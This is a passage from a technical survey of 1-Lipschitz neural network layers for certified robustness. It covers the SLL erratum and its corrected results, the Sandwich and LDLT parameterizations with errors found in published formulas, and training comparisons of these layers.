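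The loss, which came from Prach and Lampert, subtracts an offset from the score of the correct class before computing the cross-entropy, so the network has to score that class above the others by a margin. Araujo and colleagues used an offset of 1.5 × √2, the margin that certifies a radius of 1.5, and also tried √2 and 2√2. For the small network on CIFAR-10, raising only the offset from √2 to 2√2 reduced ordinary accuracy from 73.3% to 70.0% and raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 15.3% to 22.7%.

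In the original results on CIFAR-10, the largest SLL network had the highest certified accuracy of the compared methods at every radius. It certified 65.8% of test images at 36/255 (about 0.14, for pixel values between 0 and 1) and 27.3% at radius 1, compared with 64.0% and 23.7% for AOL. It also led at every radius on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, it clearly outperformed a method that computes local Lipschitz bounds at larger radii. At 72/255, for example, SLL certified 16.8% of images and the local method 12.7%. The local method was more accurate on unperturbed images (36.9% against 32.1%), but it took 41 minutes to certify the whole validation set, compared with 8 seconds for SLL. The SLL accuracies in these comparisons came from an implementation that was not 1-Lipschitz.

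### The erratum of October 2023

Kai Hu (not Bin Hu, who co-wrote the paper) found the fault while working on another approach to certified robustness. Dividing by q_i can make training unstable, so the code added a small constant to the denominator:

T_ii = Σ_j |WᵀW|_ij q_j/(q_i + 10⁻⁶).

Every entry of this T is slightly too small, by the factor q_i/(q_i + 10⁻⁶), and the proof no longer applies.

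Even with a single neuron, the constant in the formula can make the layer's Lipschitz constant much larger than 1. For a one-dimensional input and weight w, the formula without the constant gives T = w² for every q. With the constant and q = 10⁻⁶, it gives T = w²/2, so the layer's slope where the neuron is active is 1 − 2w²/T = −3, and its Lipschitz constant is 3. The Lipschitz constant is 1.000002 for q = 1 and 201 for q = 10⁻⁸.

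The error is serious only if all the q_i of overlapping neurons are very small. If just one of them is small, its T_ii is still large and the neuron contributes almost nothing. Scaling all the q_i by the same factor has no effect in the correct formula, but in the faulty one, lowering them together reduces T and allows the layer to stretch its input, which can increase margins and so reduce the training loss. The erratum does not report how small the q_i became in training.

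Araujo and colleagues give corrected results for two fixes. The first, surrogate training, keeps the constant during training and removes it before computing the certificates. The second, exponential scaling, replaces q_i with exp(q_i), which is always positive, so the constant is unnecessary. The table gives the CIFAR-10 results as percentages of test images.

| Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 | 1 |
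|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLL X-Large, original | 73.3 | 65.8 | 58.4 | 51.3 | 27.3 |
| SLL X-Large, surrogate training | 73.2 | 64.6 | 55.8 | 47.3 | 21.5 |
| SLL X-Large, exponential scaling | 73.3 | 64.8 | 55.7 | 47.1 | 20.6 |
| AOL Large | 71.6 | 64.0 | 56.4 | 49.0 | 23.7 |
| CPL X-Large | 78.5 | 64.4 | 48.0 | 33.0 | – |

After the correction, SLL has higher certified accuracy than AOL only at the smallest radius. AOL leads at 72/255 and 108/255, as the erratum acknowledges, and also at radius 1. AOL has lower ordinary accuracy, so part of the difference could reflect the trade-off that the offset controls. SLL still certifies far more images than CPL at 72/255 and 108/255, but CPL has much higher ordinary accuracy. The CPL figures come from Meunier and colleagues, while SLL was trained with Prach and Lampert's loss, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of T.

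The correction also removes most of the apparent benefit of larger networks. In the original results, certified accuracy at radius 1 rose from 20.4% for the small network to 27.3% for the largest, a gain of 6.9 points. With exponential scaling it rises from 19.4% to 20.6%, a gain of 1.2 points for almost six times as many parameters. For the small network, surrogate training gives nearly the same figures as the original code, so the constant apparently did little harm there. For the largest, the corrected certified accuracies roughly match the original results interpolated at radii 16% to 23% larger, so that network's original margins were probably inflated by about a fifth.

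On CIFAR-100, the largest SLL network still leads AOL at all four radii. With exponential scaling, its certified accuracy is 36.7%, 28.3%, 22.2% and 8.3%, compared with 33.7%, 26.3%, 20.7% and 7.8% for AOL. Part of this lead may come from normalizing the last layer, which Araujo and colleagues also did for this dataset and which is known to improve certified accuracy when there are many classes. The erratum gives no corrected figures for TinyImageNet. The revised paper keeps the original figures in its main tables and the claim in its abstract that SLL outperforms previous approaches, although a note under the abstract directs readers to the erratum.

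Kai Hu proposed a third repair, which adds the constant to both the numerator and the denominator. The ratio (q_j + 10⁻⁶)/(q_i + 10⁻⁶) is valid because adding a positive constant to every q_i gives another admissible q. The resulting accuracies were similar on CIFAR-10 and lower on CIFAR-100. Since the networks use ReLU, fixing every q_i at 1 would also have worked. This would avoid dividing by trainable numbers and exclude no function that the correct formula allows.

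Ordinary robustness tests did not reveal the error. Araujo and colleagues had tested their networks with AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks. The largest network still classified 70.3% of CIFAR-10 images correctly at radius 36/255 and 39.4% at radius 1, both above the certified accuracies claimed at the time. An attack disproves a certificate only if it changes the class of a certified image, so a false guarantee can go undetected if the attacks miss the perturbations that would violate it.

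Other published code for 1-Lipschitz layers has had similar faults. *1-Lipschitz Layers Compared* (2024) reports that the original implementation of explicitly constructed orthogonal convolutions did not produce 1-Lipschitz layers, at least in the architecture tested. The developers of *Orthogonium* found that the original code for the HouseHolder activation lacked a factor of 1/√2, which made the activation's Lipschitz constant √2.

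### SLL in the Orthogonium library

*Orthogonium* tests nonlinear layers such as SLL and CPL by computing the Jacobian on small inputs and checking that its norm does not exceed 1. The tests run before and after ten optimization steps, to detect whether the weights have left the admissible set. They would probably not have detected the error in SLL. With q near 1, the added constant changes the norm by about 2 × 10⁻⁶, far below the library's tolerance of 10⁻⁴ for activations. The error becomes large only when q is close to zero, so a reliable test would have to examine the weights of a fully trained network.

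DEEL's *convolutions*, a documentation page from the Toulouse research project behind the library, includes the source code. The dense SLL layer follows the erratum and uses exp(q_i), with each q_i initially drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. Because of the equivalence with plain row sums, this amounts to multiplying the length of each initial column by a random factor, which is between 0.37 and 2.7 for about two-thirds of the columns.

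The convolutional SLL block works differently. It normalizes the kernel with AOL and then computes

x − 2Kᵀσ(Kx + b),

where K is the normalized convolution and Kᵀ its transpose. This is the form in terms of V, with K = Vᵀ, and it is available because ReLU absorbs T. The block also declares its own trainable q, but the code that computes its output never uses it. For a ReLU layer the omission costs no expressivity.

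Two related blocks extend the design. One replaces K with an orthogonal convolution, which gives a convolutional version of the residual partner of orthogonal layers. The other changes the resolution and the number of channels, by placing an orthogonal convolution K_pre before the SLL block and another, K_post, after it. Running each convolution separately would take extra time and memory. *Orthogonium* instead merges neighbouring kernels once per batch, so the block computes

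K_post K_pre x − 2K_post Kᵀσ(K K_pre x + b)

with one convolution on the skip connection and two on the other branch. If all three original kernels are 2 × 2, each merged kernel is 3 × 3. (The paper gives 4 × 4 for the skip connection, but the code uses the padding for a 3 × 3 kernel.) The result resembles the blocks that reduce resolution in ordinary residual networks.

The library's multi-step version of AOL, which uses row sums of powers of the Gram matrix, also has a trainable q. In this version, q could in principle matter even for ReLU, because rescaling the columns of W before squaring the Gram matrix differs from weighting the row sums afterwards. For the matrix W with rows (2, 1) and (0, 1), the squared Gram matrix has rows (20, 12) and (12, 8). Weighting its row sums with q = (1, 2) gives columns of V with squared lengths of 0.60 and 0.53. Doubling the second column of W first and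 using unweighted row sums gives 0.45 and 0.71.

In DEEL's published code, however, training q has no effect on the layer. The code should multiply one axis of the matrix by exp(q) and the other by exp(−q), but it applies both factors to the same axis, where they cancel. The layer is still 1-Lipschitz because unweighted sums are also valid.

The convolutional SLL block in *Orthogonium* uses the library's ordinary AOL normalization. If it used the multi-step version instead, T would approach ‖W‖²I as the number of steps increased, and the block would approach CPL. For the columns at 120 degrees, this would recover the length that no choice of q can recover. According to its front page, the library prioritizes efficiency over exact replication, and certified accuracy may be lower than in the original papers.

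## Layers from other solutions of the general inequality

Setting H = I in the general layer inequality gives the condition WᵀW ⪯ T and ties each neuron's outgoing weights to its incoming ones. Without the skip connection (H = 0), the two sets of weights can differ. Wang and Manchester found a formula for this case and showed that networks built from it include every feedforward network that LipSDP can certify.

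### The Sandwich layer

With H = 0, the layer is x ↦ Gσ(Wᵀx + b) and the top-left block of the general inequality is the identity. A Schur complement reduces the inequality to

GᵀG + ΛWᵀWΛ ⪯ 2Λ.

The outgoing weights G and the incoming weights W therefore share one budget, which the multiplier sets. To simplify the condition, write Λ = Ψ² for a positive diagonal matrix Ψ, and define matrices A and B by G = √2·AᵀΨ and Wᵀ = √2·Ψ⁻¹B. Multiplying by Ψ⁻¹ from both sides then gives AAᵀ + BBᵀ ⪯ I. Wang and Manchester require equality, and their layer is

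x ↦ √2·AᵀΨσ(√2·Ψ⁻¹Bx + b) with AAᵀ + BBᵀ = I.

They call it the Sandwich layer. The Schur complement for this layer is 2Ψ(I − AAᵀ − BBᵀ)Ψ = 0, so it satisfies the general inequality with nothing to spare. (The main text of their paper gives Λ = ½Ψ², for which the inequality can fail. Their proof in the appendix uses the correct value, Ψ².)

A direct proof that the layer is 1-Lipschitz takes only a few lines. Let d be the difference between two inputs, z the resulting difference between the neurons' outputs, and u = Ψz. The slope restriction, weighted by Ψ², gives ‖u‖² ≤ √2·uᵀBd. The outputs of the layer differ by √2·Aᵀu, whose squared length is

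2‖u‖² − 2‖Bᵀu‖² ≤ 2√2·uᵀBd − 2‖Bᵀu‖² = ‖d‖² − ‖d − √2·Bᵀu‖² ≤ ‖d‖².

For a single neuron with one input and one output, A and B are numbers a and b with a² + b² = 1, and the layer's steepest slope is 2ab in absolute value. This is 0.96 when a = 0.6 and b = 0.8, and 1 when a = b = 1/√2. In wider layers with Ψ = I, the two linear maps can each have norm √2, so multiplying their norms can give a bound as high as 2, although the layer's Lipschitz constant is at most 1.

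If the activation is the identity function, the layer becomes the linear map 2AᵀB. Wang and Manchester prove that this form covers every matrix with norm at most 1. They treat each singular value s separately and solve a² + b² = 1 and 2ab = s, which gives

a = ½(√(1 + s) + √(1 − s)) and b = ½(√(1 + s) − √(1 − s)).

They describe Ψ as letting the optimizer search over a rich set of activations, because Ψσ(Ψ⁻¹v + b) changes the shape of σ while keeping its slopes between 0 and 1. This is true for tanh, where Ψ determines how soon each neuron saturates. For ReLU, the default in their experiments, Ψ and Ψ⁻¹ cancel and only the bias changes, so Ψ is redundant within a single layer, as T and q are in the residual form.

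An optimizer also needs a way to produce A and B from unconstrained numbers. Wang and Manchester use a version of the Cayley transform for rectangular matrices. From two free matrices X and Y, where X is square, they compute Z = X − Xᵀ + YᵀY and then

Aᵀ = (I + Z)⁻¹(I − Z) and Bᵀ = −2Y(I + Z)⁻¹.

With one neuron and one input, these formulas reduce to a = (1 − y²)/(1 + y²) and b = −2y/(1 + y²), which trace out the unit circle. For example, y = ½ gives a = 0.6 and b = −0.8.

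Each layer therefore requires a matrix inverse, which AOL and SLL avoid. For circular convolutions, a Fourier transform splits the large inverse into many small ones. A 32 × 32-pixel image needs 32 × 17 = 544 complex inverses, each with as many rows as the layer has channels.

### What completeness means

A parameterization is complete for a set of networks if it can produce every network in the set. A formula can be valid without being complete. For example, AOL always returns an admissible T, but it cannot produce the layer with three columns at 120 degrees that CPL can.

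Wang and Manchester prove that their parameterization is complete for the feedforward networks that LipSDP certifies with a diagonal multiplier. In a stack of Sandwich layers, the outgoing map of one layer and the incoming map of the next have no activation between them, so they merge into a single weight matrix:

W_k = 2Ψ_k⁻¹B_kA_(k−1)ᵀΨ_(k−1).

The stack is an ordinary feedforward network in which neighbouring weight matrices share parameters. It remains to show that the weights of any certified network have this form.

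In the ECLipsE recursion, the measure of size z_kᵀM_kz_k never grows from one layer to the next. Given a network with a certified bound of 1, one can choose A_k so that M_k = 2Ψ_kA_kA_kᵀΨ_k and obtain B_k from the equation for W_k. The recursion then becomes A_kA_kᵀ + B_kB_kᵀ = I. (If some M_k is singular, a pseudoinverse replaces the inverse.) The output of Sandwich layer k changes by √2·A_kᵀΨ_kz_k, and the squared length of this vector is z_kᵀM_kz_k. The Sandwich layer is therefore a change of coordinates that turns LipSDP's measure of size into ordinary length.

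Requiring AAᵀ + BBᵀ = I does not exclude any certified network, because A_k can be chosen so that A_kA_kᵀ = I − B_kB_kᵀ. The requirement does restrict a single Sandwich layer. A layer that satisfies only AAᵀ + BBᵀ ⪯ I is a Sandwich layer followed by a linear map of norm at most 1, which the next layer in a network absorbs.

The earlier network σ(2x + b₁) − σ(x + b₂) is an example of what a complete parameterization adds. LipSDP certifies a bound of 2 for it, so multiplying its output by ½ makes it 1-Lipschitz. The scaled network has incoming weights (2, 1) and outgoing weights (½, −½). With the multiplier diag(¼, ½), B has entries 1/√2 and ½, and the linear map after the Sandwich layer has norm exactly 1.

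By contrast, if the incoming and outgoing maps must each have norm at most 1, then Σ|vᵢwᵢ| ≤ 1 by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, where wᵢ and vᵢ are the incoming and outgoing weights of neuron i. Here the sum is 1.5, and rescaling ReLU neurons does not change it. So if the two neurons switch on at different inputs, no pair of ReLU neurons between two 1-Lipschitz linear maps can compute this function.

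Although the formula is complete for LipSDP, it cannot produce every 1-Lipschitz network. LipSDP ignores biases, so it rejects weights that give a 1-Lipschitz network only for particular biases. The theorem also covers only networks without skip connections, for which even the identity map causes difficulty. If a network with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons computes x for every real x, the neurons active at large positive x must have a combined slope of 1, and so must those active at large negative x. The slope would be 2 if all of them were active together, and LipSDP's bound must cover that case, so it cannot be below 2. A residual layer produces the identity by setting its inner part to zero. The difficulty also disappears on a bounded set of inputs, because a large bias can keep a single neuron active throughout.

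### Residual layers with a bound above 1

A simple way to get a residual layer with a bound above 1 is to multiply the inputs or outputs of a 1-Lipschitz one by a constant. Wang and Manchester argue that this misses some layers that the general inequality certifies. Their example has Lipschitz constant 1.001:

(x₁, x₂) ↦ (x₁ + σ(b₁), x₂ + 0.001σ(x₂ + b₂)).

One neuron has incoming weight 0 and outgoing weight 1, so no T satisfies G = −2WT⁻¹.

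The example shows that these particular weights cannot be obtained, but that neuron only adds a constant. With ReLU, the function is still 1.001 times a residual layer, plus a constant. The residual layer needs three neurons with T = 2002·I, two for the first coordinate (weights 1 and −1) and one for the second (weight −1).

An example from the discussion of tied weights proves the claim for functions as well. The layer x + g·ReLU(wᵀx + b) with w = (1, 0) and g = (−1, 0.1) has Lipschitz constant √1.01, and the general inequality certifies exactly this value with Λ = 1.01. The layer's Jacobian is not symmetric where the neuron is active, but a rescaled layer in residual form always has a symmetric Jacobian, however many neurons it has, so it cannot compute the same function.

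### Certifying several layers together

LipSDP allows some layers to expand distances as long as the whole network does not. In the halved two-neuron network, the incoming weights (2, 1) stretch the input by a factor of √5, and the outgoing weights have norm 1/√2. Multiplying these gives a bound of about 1.58, but the network's Lipschitz constant is at most 1.

Each Sandwich layer is 1-Lipschitz, even though dividing the same network at its hidden neurons gives layers that may expand distances. The boundary between two Sandwich layers lies between the outgoing map of one and the incoming map of the next. Each Sandwich layer can therefore be coded as a separate module with its own free parameters, and the certificate is still the joint one.

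Wang and Manchester measured the effect on networks with eight hidden layers and a bound of 1. They trained the networks to fit a function of one variable that jumps between 0 and 1, so the best fit needs the steepest slope that the bound permits. They then searched for the pairs of inputs with the largest ratio of output distance to input distance. This ratio reached 99.9% of the bound for the Sandwich network, 77.2% for an AOL network and 74.1% for an orthogonal one. In all three, every layer reached at least 99.1% of its own bound. The AOL and orthogonal networks therefore fell short because the changes that one layer preserved best were not those that the next layer preserved best. Multiplying the norms of the Sandwich network's weight matrices would give a bound of 65.9, compared with the certified bound of 1.

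### Residual blocks with several inner layers

In the residual networks common in computer vision, each skip connection usually passes over two or more layers. Araujo and colleagues allow only one. Juston, Sreenivas and colleagues (2025), in *LDLT L-Lipschitz Network*, extend the inequality to blocks with any number of inner layers. With two, the block computes

w₁ = σ(C₁x + b₁), w₂ = σ(C₂w₁ + b₂), output = Hx + Gw₂.

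(Juston and colleagues write A and B for H and G.) For a Lipschitz bound of √ρ, the matrix with block rows

(ρI − HᵀH, −C₁ᵀΛ₁, −HᵀG),

(−Λ₁C₁, 2Λ₁, −C₂ᵀΛ₂),

(−GᵀH, −Λ₂C₂, 2Λ₂ − GᵀG)

must be positive semidefinite. The two corner blocks come from the skip connection. Without them the matrix would be block-tridiagonal, as for a feedforward network.

To find weights that satisfy the condition, Juston and colleagues factor the matrix as LDLᵀ. Here L is lower triangular with identity blocks on its diagonal, and D is block-diagonal. The matrix is positive definite exactly when every block of D is, and each block is a Schur complement that depends only on the layers before it:

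D₁ = ρI − HᵀH, D₂ = 2Λ₁ − Λ₁C₁D₁⁻¹C₁ᵀΛ₁, and so on.

They set all multipliers to I and choose the weights in order. For any matrix K and any α > 0, the matrix K(αI + KᵀK)^(−1/2) has norm below 1. Multiplying it by √ρ gives H, and similar formulas give C₁, C₂ and finally G, each within the limit left by the previous blocks.

Juston and colleagues' formulas cannot produce all the weights that the semidefinite condition allows, because different weights need different multipliers and the construction uses only Λ = I. Their statement that the formulas cover the whole allowed set "up to measure-zero degeneracies" therefore cannot be true of the weights. Fixing the multiplier, whatever its value, excludes some functions for tanh but none for ReLU.

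### An omitted term in the last block

The formula that Juston and colleagues give for the last block of D contains an error. With one inner neuron, a one-dimensional input and ρ = 1, the correct block is

2 − g² − (gh + w)²/(1 − h²),

where h, g and w are the skip, outgoing and incoming weights. Squaring gh + w produces the cross term 2ghw, which the published formula omits. It therefore accepts h = 0.6 and g = w = 0.8, for which it gives exactly 0. The correct value is −1.2, and the slope of the block where the neuron is active is 0.6 + 0.64 = 1.24.

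The formulas for the weights have the same fault. In an example with two inner ReLU layers of one neuron each, α and all the free parameters are 1, except for one in the formula for G, which is 3. The formulas then give h ≈ 0.707, C₁ ≈ 0.707, C₂ = 1 and g ≈ 0.548. Where both neurons are active, the slope is about 1.09, which exceeds the intended bound of 1.

The published formulas therefore do not guarantee the bound for residual blocks. One valid repair is to double both squared terms. This covers the cross term, because the square of a sum is at most twice the sum of the squares, but it makes the weights smaller. Juston and colleagues also describe LDLT-L, a version without a skip connection, which avoids the problem because its cross term is zero.

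### The identity skip connection

CPL and SLL have H = I and ρ = 1, so D₁ = 0. The next block would need the inverse of D₁, which does not exist. The formula for H keeps the norm of H strictly below √ρ, which avoids this problem but also rules out an identity skip connection with a bound of 1. Juston and colleagues do not discuss this case. They set aside blocks with one inner layer because Araujo and colleagues had already covered them.

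The missing cases have measure zero, but the omission matters because the published formulas cannot even approximate a typical CPL or SLL layer. As h approaches 1, their inner part vanishes and the block becomes the identity map. With one inner neuron and h = 0.99, they require |gw| < 1 − h² = 0.0199, while the correct inequality permits gw as low as −1.99, close to the limit of −2 for an identity skip connection. The omitted cross term is again responsible, because for negative gw it would offset most of the other terms and allow much larger weights.

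With two or more inner layers, the inequality itself is too restrictive. When the top-left block of the matrix is zero, the rest of its block row must also be zero. A single inner layer can meet this condition with tied weights, which make the two terms in that row cancel. With two inner layers, −C₁ᵀΛ₁ and −G are in separate blocks, so they cannot cancel and each must be zero. Since G = 0, the identity map is the only network block that the inequality certifies.

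The inequality therefore cannot certify x − ReLU(ReLU(x)), although this function equals min(x, 0) and is 1-Lipschitz. The change in the second neuron's output is always zero or has the same sign as the change in x. The two slope restrictions together imply this, but no weighted sum of them does, and the certificate can use only weighted sums. To certify a deeper residual block with a useful inner part, a designer has to shrink the skip connection, accept a bound above 1, or use a different kind of constraint.

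### Results on 121 small datasets

Juston and colleagues tested their networks on 121 classification datasets from the UCI repository, a public collection of mostly tabular data. Each network had four layers with widths between 32 and 512. The abstract reports accuracy gains of 3% to 13% over SLL, and the conclusion attributes this range to the residual version, LDLT-R, at higher certified accuracy thresholds. The table lists results for each dataset, but the paper does not explain how the range was computed.

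| Measure | Median gain of LDLT-R over SLL | Datasets where LDLT-R was better | Datasets where SLL was better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary accuracy | 0.2 points | 66 | 54 |
| Certified at 36/255 | 1.2 points | 81 | 39 |
| Certified at 72/255 | 1.9 points | 83 | 38 |
| Certified at 108/255 | 1.9 points | 83 | 38 |
| Certified at 1 | 1.8 points | 80 | 35 |

The difference in ordinary accuracy is not statistically significant, while the differences in certified accuracy are significant but depend on the residual certificate being correct. If the code uses the published formulas, the true Lipschitz constants may exceed 1 and the certified figures for LDLT-R may be too high, as happened with SLL before its erratum.

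The version without a skip connection does not have this problem. Its ordinary accuracy was better than SLL's on 86 of the 121 datasets, with a median gain of 1.1 points, but its certified accuracy was lower at every radius, by a median of 0.8 to 2.3 points. Sandwich networks had the best certified accuracy of the methods compared.

The LDLᵀ construction needs matrix square roots, and the number of operations to compute them grows with the cube of the layer width. Juston and colleagues replace them with Cholesky factors, which take about one-eighth as many operations as an eigenvalue decomposition. Even so, they report that deep residual networks become numerically unstable without more robust Cholesky routines, and that convolutional versions require too much computation to train on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or TinyImageNet.

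Initialization is another difficulty. Juston, Sreenivas and colleagues (2026), in *LDLT L-Lipschitz Network Weight Parameterization Initialization*, calculated that a layer with standard random weights reduces the variance from 1 at its input to 0.41 at its output. Much larger initial weights raised the output variance to 0.9, but the network still trained better with the standard weights on a particle-physics dataset.

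### Equilibrium models

The same inequality applies to networks whose neurons feed back into one another. An equilibrium model has no sequence of hidden layers. Its hidden state z is the solution of

z = σ(Rz + Ux + b),

and its output is Yz plus a constant. The feedback matrix R may connect every neuron to every other. A feedforward network is the special case in which R connects each layer only to the next.

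The derivation of LipSDP carries over with one extra term, because the input to the neurons now changes by Rz + Ud, where z again stands for the change in the hidden state. For a Lipschitz bound of 1, the condition becomes

2Λ − ΛR − RᵀΛ ⪰ YᵀY + ΛUUᵀΛ.

With R = 0, this is the condition for the H = 0 layer. If the left-hand side is positive definite, the equation also has at most one solution for each input x. The difference z between two solutions for the same x would satisfy 2zᵀΛ(Rz − z) ≥ 0, which is possible only if z = 0.

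For a single neuron, a suitable Λ exists exactly when |yu| ≤ 1 − r, so negative feedback (r < 0) permits larger weights. With r = −3, the product of the incoming and outgoing weights can be as large as 4, because feedback reduces the neuron's response to a quarter of its value without feedback.

Constructing such a model is algebraically easier than constructing a feedforward network. Choose U, Y and the positive diagonal matrix Λ freely, together with any positive definite P and skew-symmetric S, and set

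R = I − ½Λ⁻¹(YᵀY + ΛUUᵀΛ + P) + Λ⁻¹S.

Substitution shows that the condition holds with a margin of P. According to Wang and Manchester, direct parameterizations of LipSDP began with work on equilibrium networks in 2020. The formula above does not work for feedforward networks because it generally produces a dense R, and these networks need most of R to be zero. The Sandwich construction preserves those zeros. Equilibrium models have the disadvantage of having to solve an equation for every input, usually by iteration.

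Several layers that follow from the general inequality also have a role in deep equilibrium models. According to Juston and colleagues, *Exploiting Connections between Lipschitz Structures for Certifiably Robust Deep Equilibrium Models* (Havens and colleagues, 2023) shows how CPL, SLL, AOL and Sandwich structures interact in these models.

### GroupSort and constraints that couple neurons

The constraints that Pauli, Havens and colleagues use for GroupSort in place of slope restriction also lead to a condition for single layers. If v is the change in a group's inputs and z the change in its outputs, then ‖z‖ ≤ ‖v‖, and the entries of z have the same sum as those of v. For any λ ≥ 0 and any real number μ, it follows that

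vᵀKv ≥ zᵀKz, where K = λI + μ11ᵀ

and 1 is the vector of ones. For a layer x ↦ Gσ(Wᵀx + b) with a single group, the same argument as before shows that the layer is 1-Lipschitz if

GᵀG ⪯ K and WKWᵀ ⪯ I.

With several groups, K has one such block for each.

If μ = 0, the condition requires only that the two linear maps have norm at most 1 after rescaling each group, so it gives a rescaled product bound. Sorting also preserves the sum, and using this fact can tighten the bound. For example, suppose the input is a single number x, the group receives x and −x, and the output adds the two sorted values. Both weight vectors have norm √2, so the product bound is 2, but the output is always zero. Choosing μ > 0 and letting λ approach zero gives bounds as close to zero as desired.

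The off-diagonal entries of K couple the neurons in a group, as the invalid multiplier in LipSDP-Network did. The coupling is valid here because it relies on the preserved sum of the whole group, not on comparisons between neurons with different inputs.

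## What training experiments say about the choice of layer

A formula for T determines which layers are possible, but not which of them training will produce. A less conservative choice is useful only if the trained network has larger margins. In 2026, Kuang and colleagues trained Sandwich, AOL, CPL and SLL networks under the same Lipschitz bounds and compared them with two kinds of network that rely on the product bound alone.

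### Four certified layers on MNIST

The networks learned to classify MNIST digits under ten bounds between 10 and 100. Every network had hidden layers of 100 neurons and trained for 200 epochs with Adam. The Sandwich and AOL networks had two hidden layers. The CPL and SLL networks had two residual layers between orthogonal input and output maps.

Kuang and colleagues trained the other two kinds of network, an ordinary ReLU network and what they call a quadrature network, with a multiple of the product bound added to the loss. Every 200 steps they multiplied the weight of this penalty by the ratio of the current bound to the permitted one, so the weight grew whenever the bound was too high. A quadrature network replaces each number v in a hidden layer with the pair cos v and sin v, with a trainable scale for v. The squared derivatives of the pair add up to 1, so the activation preserves the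 length of every small change.

The table gives the training loss at the tightest and the loosest bound, averaged over roughly the last 1,000 batches. For the penalized networks, the average includes only steps at which the bound held. The table also converts the losses to certified radii, because losses are hard to interpret as robustness. An image with cross-entropy loss ℓ has a margin of at least −ln(e^ℓ − 1), and dividing this margin by √2 times the bound gives a certified radius.

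| Network | Loss at bound 10 | Radius for an image with that loss | Loss at bound 100 | Radius for an image with that loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPL | 3.05 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.57 | 2.93 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.106 |
| SLL | 3.95 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.55 | 2.35 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.092 |
| Sandwich | 4.40 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.55 | 2.09 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.125 |
| Quadrature, penalized | 5.48 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.53 | 8.40 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.131 |
| ReLU, penalized | 3.30 × 10⁻³ | 0.40 | 1.52 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.127 |
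| AOL | 1.66 × 10⁻² | 0.29 | 5.51 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.086 |

CPL had the lowest loss at the three tightest bounds, and the quadrature network did at the other seven. The networks differed much less in robustness than in loss. At bound 100, AOL's loss was about 650 times that of the quadrature network, but its radius was only about a third smaller. Test accuracy ranged from 98.05% to 98.79% across all the networks. Kuang and colleagues did not report certified accuracy.

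Comparing CPL with SLL is the cleanest test of T, because their networks differ only in the formula for T. CPL had the lower loss at every bound, by a factor of 1.2 to 8. We would expect this if SLL's absolute row sums make T larger than necessary. At bound 10, however, the difference corresponds to only about 3% of the radius.

Comparing AOL with SLL shows the effect of the layer's form. With ReLU, the extra variables q in SLL add no new functions, so the two use essentially the same T, but AOL's loss at bound 10 is 42 times SLL's. This is probably because a linear layer followed by ReLU discards the signal at inactive neurons, which Prach and Lampert had avoided by using MaxMin. The orthogonal input and output maps in the SLL network may also have helped.

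*1-Lipschitz Layers Compared*, an earlier comparison of memory use, speed and certified accuracy, also supported the use of skip connections. Brau and colleagues credit it with showing that the residual term in CPL and SLL improves performance. Fabio Brau co-wrote it with Prach and Lampert, who had designed AOL and so were reporting a result against their own layer. The 2026 tutorial refers readers to this comparison instead of ranking the layers, since the best choice depends on the available memory and computation, the architecture and the radius.

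### Looser bounds and the limits of optimization

The results at bound 100 are little help in judging how conservative each certificate is. Multiplying the scores of the CPL network trained at bound 10 by ten gives a CPL network with bound 100 and margins ten times as large. Even if a single image accounted for the whole loss of an average batch of 60, that image's loss would fall below 10⁻¹⁷ after this scaling. Training at bound 100 reached a loss of only 2.93 × 10⁻⁷. The certificate therefore allowed a far lower loss than the optimizer found, and the results mainly measure how quickly each method reduces a loss that is already negligible.

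The Sandwich and penalized ReLU networks lead to the same conclusion. The Sandwich parameterization covers every feedforward network that LipSDP certifies, including every network that the penalized ReLU method can use. At bound 10, the penalized ReLU network's loss was 7.5 times the Sandwich network's, and the less conservative certificate may well have contributed to this gap. At the three loosest bounds, the penalized ReLU network had a slightly lower loss, which can only be due to a difference in training. The penalty also favors rescaling the neurons, which removes part of the looseness in the product bound.

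Kuang and colleagues take their results as evidence that the product bound is a better basis for training than the semidefinite methods. Much of their method's advantage comes from the activation. With the same penalty, the ReLU network's loss was 1.8 to 12 times the quadrature network's. The quadrature network also has about 12% more weights, because each hidden neuron has two outputs, a sine and a cosine. Nobody has tested whether a semidefinite layer would benefit from a similar activation. The certificates for activations with slopes between 0 and 1 do not apply to sine and cosine, whose slopes are sometimes negative.

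The experiment is also small, and Kuang and colleagues were testing their own method. They used the same learning rate for every network and reported no repeated runs. SLL's loss rose slightly when the bound increased from 46.4 to 59.9, although a looser bound should permit a lower loss. Small differences between neighbouring results are therefore unreliable.

### Autoencoders that only match a linear method

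In a second experiment, Kuang and colleagues trained autoencoders, which compress an image to a few numbers (here between 8 and 128) and then reconstruct it. They compared the results with principal component analysis (PCA), the best linear method for this task. PCA projects each image onto a subspace, and this projection is 1-Lipschitz.

At every code size, the mean squared errors per pixel of CPL and SLL were within 0.00002 of PCA's. With a code of 32 numbers, the error was 0.01724 for PCA and 0.01725 for both CPL and SLL. AOL and Sandwich were worse, at 0.02018 and 0.01910, and the quadrature network had a lower error, 0.01328.

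The structure of the networks makes this result plausible. CPL and SLL only have to set the inner part of each residual layer to zero, because the orthogonal maps at either end can compute the PCA projection. T has no effect on this solution. The AOL and Sandwich networks need large biases to behave like a linear map, which seems to be harder to learn. The agreement between CPL and SLL therefore suggests that both learned the linear solution, and provides no evidence about which T is better when the nonlinearity matters.

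The quadrature network's lower error does not show that it is better at a given Euclidean Lipschitz constant. Each network also learned an invertible linear change of coordinates, and the bound of 1 applies to distances measured in those coordinates. If this change stretches some directions much more than others, the network can expand Euclidean distances by a large factor. PCA, by contrast, is 1-Lipschitz in the Euclidean norm.

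### Block reflector layers

Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, proposed a layer that is easy to place in the framework of this condition. From a matrix W with more rows than columns, they compute the linear map

I − 2W(WᵀW)⁻¹Wᵀ.

This is the residual form with T = WᵀW and no activation between W and its transpose. The map is orthogonal because it reverses every direction in the column space of W and leaves the perpendicular directions unchanged. T satisfies WᵀW ⪯ T with equality, so it is the least conservative solution possible. T is usually not diagonal, but it doesn't need to be, because Lai and colleagues apply the activation, MaxMin, after the linear map.

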